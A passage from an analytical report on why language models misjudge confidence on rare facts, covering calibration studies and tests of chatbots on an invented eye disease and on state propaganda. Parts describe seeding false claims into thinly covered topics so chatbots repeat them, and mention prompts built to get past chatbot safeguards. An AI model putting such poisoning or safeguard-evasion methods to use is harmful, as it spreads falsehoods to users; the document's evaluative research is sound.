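That failure is clear in Model B, whose confidence falls by 10 points while its accuracy falls by 80. But its confidence scores are easy to correct, because anyone who has seen enough of its past answers can learn to read 0.95 as 1.00 and 0.85 as 0.20. This doesn't work for Model A, which gives every answer the same score. Even Model B's scores don't separate its one right answer on the obscure topics from the four wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

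### Facts that appear only once

Statistics alone give a reason to expect errors on rare facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered facts that follow no rule, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn a rule for telling that 572 is smaller than 120,523, but there is no rule for working out what the stranger ate. How often a model trained only on true statements of facts like the stranger's lunch would generate false ones depends on how many of the facts appear exactly once in the training text.

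The connection comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised. Suppose the training text holds 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest didn't contain the birthday it gave. A new statement from the same source would therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday the text had never mentioned.

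A model that predicts such text well must assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It has learned what these statements look like but not the dates in them, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so the statements it generates about unseen birthdays are almost always false. The model should therefore produce false birthdays about 20% of the time, even though every statement it trained on was true. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have memorised all of them.

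Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let *s* be the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question has an answer exactly once in the data. Let *N* be the number of examples and *w* the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

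*s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It compares the model's total probability for the answers it rates as likely with the total probability of those answers in the true distribution of text. In the birthday example, *s* is 0.20, *w* is 364 and *N* is 100 million. The two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 0.18 minus *δ*. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 0.08 minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to *s*.

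The assumptions are strong: each right answer is random, unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way, and the training text contains no errors. The 2023 version assumes instead that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound gives no information once the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one also assumes something about how probable those statements are.

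The result also concerns *base models*, the raw text predictors that companies later train into assistants. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in the sense of *δ*. Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) made the same trade-off deliberately. Concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well made it less calibrated, but it generated fewer falsehoods.

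If only one document answers a question, no other document contradicts it, so the singleton rate partly measures how much of a subject depends on single sources. But Kalai and colleagues assume in their proof that the training text contains no false claims, so every single source is right. They expect real training text to produce more errors than their bound, but don't calculate how many more. The bound also doesn't explain errors about frequently mentioned facts. Kalai and Vempala observe that even uncited papers usually appear on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so models that invent references must do so for some other reason.

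A model can make these errors without being overconfident. When a well-calibrated base model produces a date for a stranger's birthday, it gives that date a probability of about 1 in 365. The answer contains only the date, so a user who asks once sees no sign of the doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

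Later training can make confidence less reliable. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, but less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. But training can also teach models to hedge or decline. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes such models as well as ones that answer fluently but wrongly about obscure topics.

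### Familiar names

Models have an internal signal of whether they know a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested two small Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the models with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into separate features.

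Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features partly control whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous player. When they removed the feature from the weights, the model declined far less often. The feature works partly by affecting how the model retrieves facts, since it reduces attention to the name in later parts of the model.

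An internal signal of familiarity can also make a model answer when it should not. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. Across the full set of questions, this change reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

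However, the signal concerns the name, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. An invented detail about a famous player pairs a familiar name with something absent from the model's training data. If models usually decline because a name is unfamiliar, a model may answer a question about that detail more readily than one about an unknown player, although it has just as little information. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this case.

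### Rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, measured models' confidence and accuracy in diagnosing diseases, some much rarer than others. They gave the models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 real patients and asked for up to five possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. They classed a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

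Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right disease first for 40.6% of patients with less rare diseases and 4.3% of those with ultra-rare ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence would have been roughly 0.83 on the less rare diseases and 0.77 on the ultra-rare ones. These estimates are rough because Jiang and colleagues used a slightly different test of a right diagnosis when they calculated ECE. But the estimates suggest that confidence fell by about 5 points while accuracy fell by 36, a pattern similar to Model B's.

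Like Model B, this model could still rank its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.905 on ultra-rare cases, although this is based on only about 40 right answers. The probabilities of its words had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, which is worse than guessing. For ultra-rare diseases, a system that kept only the answers with the most probable wording would have favoured wrong diagnoses. Smaller models were worse at ranking by stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.777 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.571 for a 7-billion one and 0.509 for Llama 3.1 8B.

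Ranking answers by confidence, however well it's done, can't make up for a shortage of right answers. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases and a clinic acts on a share *c* of its answers, at most *p*/*c* of those answers can be right. The 32-billion-parameter model gets 43 of 1,000 ultra-rare cases right, so even with perfect ranking, at least 57 of its 100 most confident diagnoses would be wrong. When the clinic acted on the most confident 16% of the model's answers, 16% of those were right. Perfect ranking would have raised that to 27%.

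Rarity probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. A few well-known diseases dominate the less rare group. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the eight small models were two to six times less accurate on ultra-rare diseases, instead of nine to twenty-five times. The accuracy of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning turned on, fell only from 49.5% to 22.4%.

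### Obscure products

The clearest case of confidence that hardly moves comes from product recommendations. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the last 30 items that a user had rated or bought and asked for ten more. The models had no access to the catalogue, and Ravikumar checked whether each suggestion was in it:

| Catalogue | Number of items | Suggestions found in the catalogue | Models' confidence |
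|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 62,423 | 97–99% | Too low in all four |
| Yelp businesses | 150,346 | 61–88% | Too low in three, too high in one |
| Amazon toys | 890,874 | 39–51% | Too high in all four |

Every model's average stated confidence was between 67 and 86 out of 100 on every catalogue. Each model's average stayed about the same across the catalogues Ravikumar tested it on, so whether it was overconfident or underconfident depended mainly on the catalogue.

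Ravikumar found the same pattern within the toy catalogue after grouping users by the popularity of an item they had chosen but the models did not see. The share of Mistral Large's suggestions that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1% for the popular half to 28.2% for the obscure half, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. The models' confidence was essentially unchanged. Discarding the least confident ones reduced the share of suggestions missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points.

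Some of this may be because a model asked how confident it is in a recommendation rates how well the item suits the user, not whether the item exists. When Ravikumar mentioned the catalogue in the prompt, Claude's confidence in its Yelp suggestions fell from 67 to 53 even though more of them were in the catalogue, while Llama's rose from 75 to 86. A toy that is missing from the catalogue may also exist elsewhere, and the title-matching software was wrong about roughly 22% of the Amazon items that Ravikumar checked by hand. The results are strong evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide here, but weaker evidence that the models had no better information to give.

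### The same questions in other languages

Comparing languages keeps the questions the same while coverage varies. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used professional translations of school and university questions into 16 African languages, most of which have little usable text on the web. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were right about half as often in these languages as in English. The AUROC of their word probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

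Their ECE in the African languages was 0.43. Grimbly reduced it to about 0.05 with *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve that converts each confidence value into a more accurate one. The curve always rises, so the answers stay in the same order of confidence and AUROC doesn't change.

Grimbly also calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer if it had to decline its least confident answers until its error rate was no higher than in English. The share was only 7.6%. Recalibration did not raise it, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%. A recalibrated model could accurately estimate that about four in ten of its answers are right, but it would be little better at identifying which ones.

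Confidence may be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones on hard questions in any language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54. When Grimbly kept just enough hard English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages, the AUROC gap between the languages almost disappeared. When Grimbly compared questions of equal English difficulty, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so this comparison can't show whether the gap comes from weaker confidence signals or harder questions. The distinction matters less to users, because under either explanation confidence is least informative on the topics the model knows least about.

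### Popular wrong answers

Models often give a well-known wrong answer when they lack the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. It measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of languages in which they have a Wikipedia page. Roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the type of question, named a person or place more popular than the correct one.

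The models were also more confident in these familiar errors. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, the correlation between confidence and the number of shared documents was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The other models had lower but positive correlations on both, and larger Qwen models were no better than smaller ones. There was no correlation for birthplaces, perhaps because very few documents mention both a player and a home town.

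Popularity can therefore help to correct confidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, first from the model's confidence alone and then from its confidence and the count of shared documents:

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Corrected using confidence alone | 0.052 | 0.840 |
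| Corrected using confidence and shared documents | 0.050 | 0.877 |

Ordinary recalibration accounts for nearly all the improvement in ECE, as it did in the African languages. The count of shared documents improves the ranking because it adds information that the model's confidence lacked. With all three popularity measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The correction also improved ranking for models and question types absent from the network's training data, though by less. Asking the model to estimate popularity helped less than counting documents.

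Adjusting a model's confidence by the number of documents about a subject is the most direct remedy for the failure in premise 3, because that number should rise and fall with coverage. Hardly any Wikipedia documents would have mentioned both Thomas Germain and hot-dog eating, so the adjustment should leave little confidence in his title. It should also leave little confidence in a village library's correct opening hours. Low confidence is reasonable when evidence is missing, but it doesn't distinguish the false claim from the true one. Ni and colleagues also tested only answers from memory, whereas the chatbots had found Germain's title on a web page.

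### How retrieved pages affect confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that irrelevant pages raise a model's confidence in its answer. Such pages should not change its confidence, because a search is just as likely to return them when the answer is wrong as when it is right. They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and stated their confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. Average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.55 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

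To find the cause, they gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two other passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The models' average confidence rose when the added passages were irrelevant, and also when they were on the right subject but did not contain the answer. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence was about the same as with the right passage alone, but ECE rose by about a third. These models seem to have treated the amount of text as support. If that also happens when the one relevant passage is false, a chatbot could be more confident in a lone false page when its search also returns unrelated pages.

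Liu and colleagues did not test that case, because every set of passages in these comparisons included the right one. Under the rules they proposed, a model should return to the answer and confidence it had without the passages if they conflict or none of them helps. Training on about 2,000 examples that followed these rules improved ECE by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and by 8.0% on others. But a model can apply the rules only if it can tell that something is wrong with the passages, and a false page that nothing contradicts looks like a helpful one.

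Retrieval can also make confidence much more accurate. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models had to judge which level of confidence a scientific statement deserved. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level for 48.7% of the statements from memory and for 89.3% after it searched the web. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. These searches evidently found good evidence, which searches on thinly covered subjects lack. The two results are compatible, since documents can inflate confidence when they are uninformative.

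The closest measurements of how models treat a lone false source come from experiments with other aims. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only wrong evidence for word problems, and its confidence rose. This supports premise 3, but the model is old and the problems were not obscure facts. The experiment by Metales and colleagues used invented people, which is closer to the case of Germain's page. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted far fewer single false reports in that experiment once it could answer "unsure", so the choice between true and false had often hidden its uncertainty about a lone source.

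## Tests of chatbots with invented and disputed claims

In most experiments, researchers chose or wrote the passages that a model read. But the chatbots that people use every day search the live web and run under their companies' instructions and filters, and a company can change an answer that embarrasses it. Testers have tried these chatbots on false claims they had just invented, which nobody had disputed, and on propaganda that fact-checkers had already debunked. If chatbots accept false claims most easily when nothing contradicts them, they should repeat the invented claims more often than the debunked propaganda. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking and an earlier test in medicine both fit that prediction.

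### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. The team published two blog posts, the first in mid-March, and then two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review.

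An attentive reader would have known that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and his university does not exist. At least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanked a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". It also contradicted textbooks by giving the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and by mentioning skin types Q and Z, although the scale that dermatologists use runs from I to VI.

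The most obvious of these clues were in the body of the paper. The abstract reads much like the summary of an ordinary trial, with fifty participants, a control group and a highly significant result. A chatbot that retrieved only the abstract would have had the odd skin types and wavelengths as clues, but no statement that the participants were made up.

Chatbots were repeating the claim by the end of April 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, citing Nature, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. The first paper went online only on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so the blog posts alone may have produced some of these answers. The earliest answers probably came through retrieval, since the first post was only about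 six weeks old, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the case mainly as a lesson about training data.

The chatbots' answers depended on how the question was worded. Some testers asked about bixonimania by name, which presupposes that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other well-documented conditions, even though no document denied that bixonimania existed. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens, she told Scientific American. The chatbots would probably have suggested a common condition to a user with an ordinary complaint, and were more likely to suggest bixonimania to someone whose symptoms fitted nothing else.

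In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. The paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a source for it. Patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time, which seemed to fit the invented explanation. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, though nobody measured this. Although the paper appeared to corroborate the claim, it added no independent evidence, because there were no cases of bixonimania to observe.

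Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and Nature published its report on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second paper, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content", after it had been online for almost two years. In 2026 chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania to users who listed its symptoms, and several began to give corrected answers after Nature's report. As with the hot-dog ranking, it is hard to know whether the new text changed the answers or the companies intervened.

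Strictly speaking, bixonimania was never uncontested, because the papers that asserted it also contained admissions that they were fake. Outside those papers, the first public correction appears to have been the retraction. The chatbots therefore had no outside dispute to find, and they missed or ignored the admissions in the papers. This resembles the experiments on negation neglect, in which models came to treat claims in documents as true even though the documents labelled them false.

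The case shows that a small team can choose a topic nobody has written about and use four short texts to get several major chatbots to repeat a false medical claim. It doesn't show how often chatbots do this, because there is no count of the questions the testers asked or of the correct answers. The team also didn't include, for comparison, a disease that it had invented and then publicly debunked.

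### Propaganda that fact-checkers had debunked

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested chatbots on false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes the method. NewsGuard supplied 15 narratives, with a fact-check of each. For each narrative, the testers wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question about why it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web search available, and collected 180 answers.

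An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and all six debunked the one about the monastery.

The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, though as a group they debunked most of the narratives. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked them, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The result for Bing rests on fewer than 15 summaries, because Bing produced one for under half of the questions.

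NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Search engines failed more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries. The chatbots' advantage may be larger than it appears, because one accurate link was enough for a search to pass, whether or not anyone would open it.

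Google objected to the method. Its spokesperson told NPR that many of the supposedly failed responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The first objection has some merit, because the three-quarters figure counts muddled answers as failures. The second matters for estimating how many users see false answers, but it matters less for finding out where chatbots go wrong, because rare questions are where errors are likely under premise 5. Google also said it had already updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had passed to Microsoft. Anyone who repeats those 30 questions may therefore see an improvement that does not extend to other questions.

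One of the failures involved a claim that looked much like an uncontested one. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and began giving details. Le Point had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said in the sixth paragraph, and again at the end, that it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments. It had evidently detected that the claim depended on a single report, but it put the warning where many readers would not see it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but does not excuse the paragraphs above it.

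ChatGPT handled a similar gap better. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no audited data to support them. It gave these reasons for doubt without citing anyone who disputed the figure.

Three-quarters is a rough figure. If the 180 answers were independent, its margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But each of the six chatbots answered two questions on each narrative, and if one chatbot gets a narrative wrong, others are likely to as well. If the correlation between answers on the same narrative were 0.5, each set of 12 answers would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 16 points.

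### The dispute over NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard's own audits in 2025 had found more false answers. The most widely cited concerned the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had carried, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that a third of the answers repeated the claims as fact. In August a broader NewsGuard audit of ten AI tools found false information in 35% of answers on news topics, up from 18% a year before, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

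That increase is partly because many chatbots declined questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every one in 2025. A refusal doesn't count as a false answer, so a chatbot that stops declining can give false answers to a larger share of questions even if it is no less accurate when it answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues, reported far fewer false answers. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They did four separate runs from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers. These figures are also rough, because all 416 answers were to the same 13 questions.

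They also recorded which answers linked to the Pravda network. Their questions were of three types, and the number of answers to each follows from the design:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

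Many of the details in the last row were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, so the table comes close to comparing contested claims with uncontested ones on the same chatbots on the same day. The links to Pravda pages appeared only on topics with little coverage, and almost all came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with a link used it to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while a third presented the Pravda page as one side of conflicting reports.

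Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's March report because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for scoring answers, used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The first problem is the most serious, because nobody else can check the other two without the prompts and scoring rules.

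The August audit shows how much the type of prompt can affect the error rate. NewsGuard asked neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the claim was true, and malicious ones that tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The German broadcaster DW obtained unpublished figures from NewsGuard and reported that the chatbots answered neutral and leading questions wrongly only about 16% of the time. This figure is a better guide to how often chatbots mislead people than one that includes malicious prompts, because someone who asks a chatbot to write propaganda already knows what the answer will contain.

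The choice of chatbots also accounts for some of the gap. Alyukov's team did not test the two that did worst in NewsGuard's August audit, Inflection's (57%) and Perplexity (47%). Gemini's results were fairly close, at 17% in the audit and 13.5% in the team's study.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells data that AI companies can use to block false claims. In a release about that product, it reported that leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time and that a model using NewsGuard's safeguards never did. The commercial interest is a reason for NewsGuard to disclose its methods, but it does not mean the figures are wrong.

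Later work favours the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, automatically generated questions from a sample of documented propaganda and news and put them to five prominent models. They found much less propaganda than the small audits had suggested, and very little in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. In an informal check published in November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot now rejected two of NewsGuard's test claims and linked to fact-checks. This doesn't show how the chatbots would have answered in March, because by November the claims had been publicly debunked for months.

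The two sides agree that chatbots fail where there are few reliable sources. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, writes that nearly all the chatbots correctly described the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages. But several repeated a story about a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen, who supposedly died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Before the story spread, a search for the name would have returned little besides an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Sadeghi also reports that chatbots linked to Pravda more often when tested in Finnish, Danish, Gaelic and other languages with little reliable material.

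NewsGuard thinks that Russia is deliberately "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to absorb. Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots use Pravda only because nothing better exists, and argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But Pravda publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, so it will fill many voids without aiming at any. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found large numbers of Pravda articles in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, although they filter it first.

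### Answers before and after a fact-check

If contradiction protects chatbots from false claims, they should repeat debunked claims less often than similar false claims that nobody has debunked. According to NPR, a working paper by Wack on this question finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR also reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks enter the training data.

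That second finding matches *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of 2,268 responses and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true. The models rejected claims 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% when none had.

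These percentages also reveal roughly how many of the fabrications had a fact-check. If *u* is that share and every fabrication received equally many responses, then

0.93*u* + 0.76(1 − *u*) = 0.81

which gives *u* ≈ 0.29, or about 19 of the 63. So around 44 fabrications had no certified fact-check at all, although they came from documented operations of the kind that professionals watch for.

The fact-checks may not account for all of the 17-point difference, because fact-checkers choose prominent claims, which also attract ordinary reporting. But the models echoed the vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were old enough to be in their training data, which suggests that the corrections had some effect of their own. The abstract describes this part of the analysis as exploratory.

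The same figures count against a strong version of the argument about uncontested claims. Even if every fabrication the models repeated lacked a fact-check, they would have repeated only about 4% of the fabrications without one. When the models failed, they usually hedged. A claim without a certified fact-check may still be contested, however, because a news report or an official denial may have contradicted it. The models' training data also contain a great deal about Russian disinformation, which is a general reason to doubt such claims. The data provided no comparable reason to doubt a paper about eyelids.

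From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before they published, and again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of the later six were earlier mistakes that at least one model kept making. In the sixth, which was new, Grok stopped repeating a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

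Some corrections clearly came from the articles. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they changed their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, while two other Gemini models still called the picture real. Chance may have contributed to other corrections. A model that gives a false answer half the time will correct about half of its errors on a second attempt, even if nothing on the web has changed. The trial had no comparison group of claims without a fact-check. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted to a rate.

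OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the products most people use, and Google added that some of the models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts linked to social media posts but did not include the images or videos themselves. This criticism is fair, because most of the errors concerned images and videos, and a model that can't see them has to guess from the surrounding text. Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest only after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so the result does not show how Gemini would have answered before anyone had published a correction.

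New claims are especially difficult because corrections take time. DW reports that chatbots fail more often on false stories that are still spreading, when the chatbots can't yet find a fact-check. *RealFactBench* (2025), an older test, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o relied on its memory. The model correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024, but only 49% of the most recent ones.

Models can use a correction well when given one. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which adding summaries of relevant PolitiFact fact-checks raised the best system's score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The summaries made the task much easier, since a fact-check states the verdict. Chatbots can also find corrections that most of their users would miss, because they can search across languages. Mike Caulfield,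 who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only published rebuttal was in Turkish, which the chatbots found and summarised in English.

### Comparing invented claims with debunked ones

Several chatbots repeated the claims about bixonimania and the hot-dog ranking, while chatbots in the NPR test rejected most of the propaganda. This fits the argument, but the tests differed in much more than whether other sources contradicted the claims. The first answers about bixonimania came from chatbots more than two years older than the ones NPR tested. Companies also have much more reason to guard against war propaganda, which brings them bad publicity, than against false claims about journalists' eating habits. Finally, tests in which chatbots accept an invented claim are more likely to be published, because a made-up disease that every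 chatbot rejected would make a less interesting story.

The wording of the questions affects the comparison in the other direction, because half of NPR's questions assumed that the false event had happened, which should have made the chatbots do worse. Asking what bixonimania is also assumes that it exists, but a user who only described symptoms made no such assumption.

The headline rates can't be compared directly either, because each test counted failures in its own way:

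| Test | Claims | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, from Sadeghi | 15 stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim, by unpublished rules | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025, from Axios | False claims on news topics | Containing false information | 35% |
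| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 63 fabrications | Repeating the claim | 3% |
| The same responses | The same 63 | Anything short of rejecting it | 19% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 narratives | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

The fourth and fifth rows describe the same responses, but the failure rate is six times higher under one definition of failure than under the other. That is nearly as large as the ratio between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% that Alyukov's team found.

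Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because they hold the chatbots and the scoring constant. In three such comparisons, chatbots did better when false claims had been publicly contradicted. Models rejected fabrications more often when a fact-check existed, Pravda links appeared on obscure questions but not on widely debunked ones, and Full Fact recorded fewer errors after it had published. The effects are moderate, and none of the three studies randomly assigned which claims would be debunked. The results support the view that contradiction helps deployed chatbots reject false claims, but not the stronger view that chatbots accept most false claims that nobody has contradicted.

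The evidence for the two parts of Premise 5 is uneven. Bixonimania and the hot-dog ranking show that one person can, with very little effort, get chatbots to repeat an invented claim by choosing a thinly covered topic. States and their allies have the means to do this on a larger scale. In July 2026, researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet under EU sanctions, and found that chatbots including Gemini cited the outlet (Euronews, 2026).

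It is harder to say how common such topics are, because none of these tests sampled the questions people really ask. The best clue is that only about 29% of the 63 fabrications had a certified fact-check. If fact-checks were the only source of contradiction, coverage would be 0.29, and a lack of contradiction should raise an undecided reader's belief in a claim only from 0.50 to 0.58. The true figure must be higher for news about a war, because ordinary reporting also contradicts false claims. It is probably lower for minor ailments, small businesses and private individuals, because fact-checkers seldom write about them.

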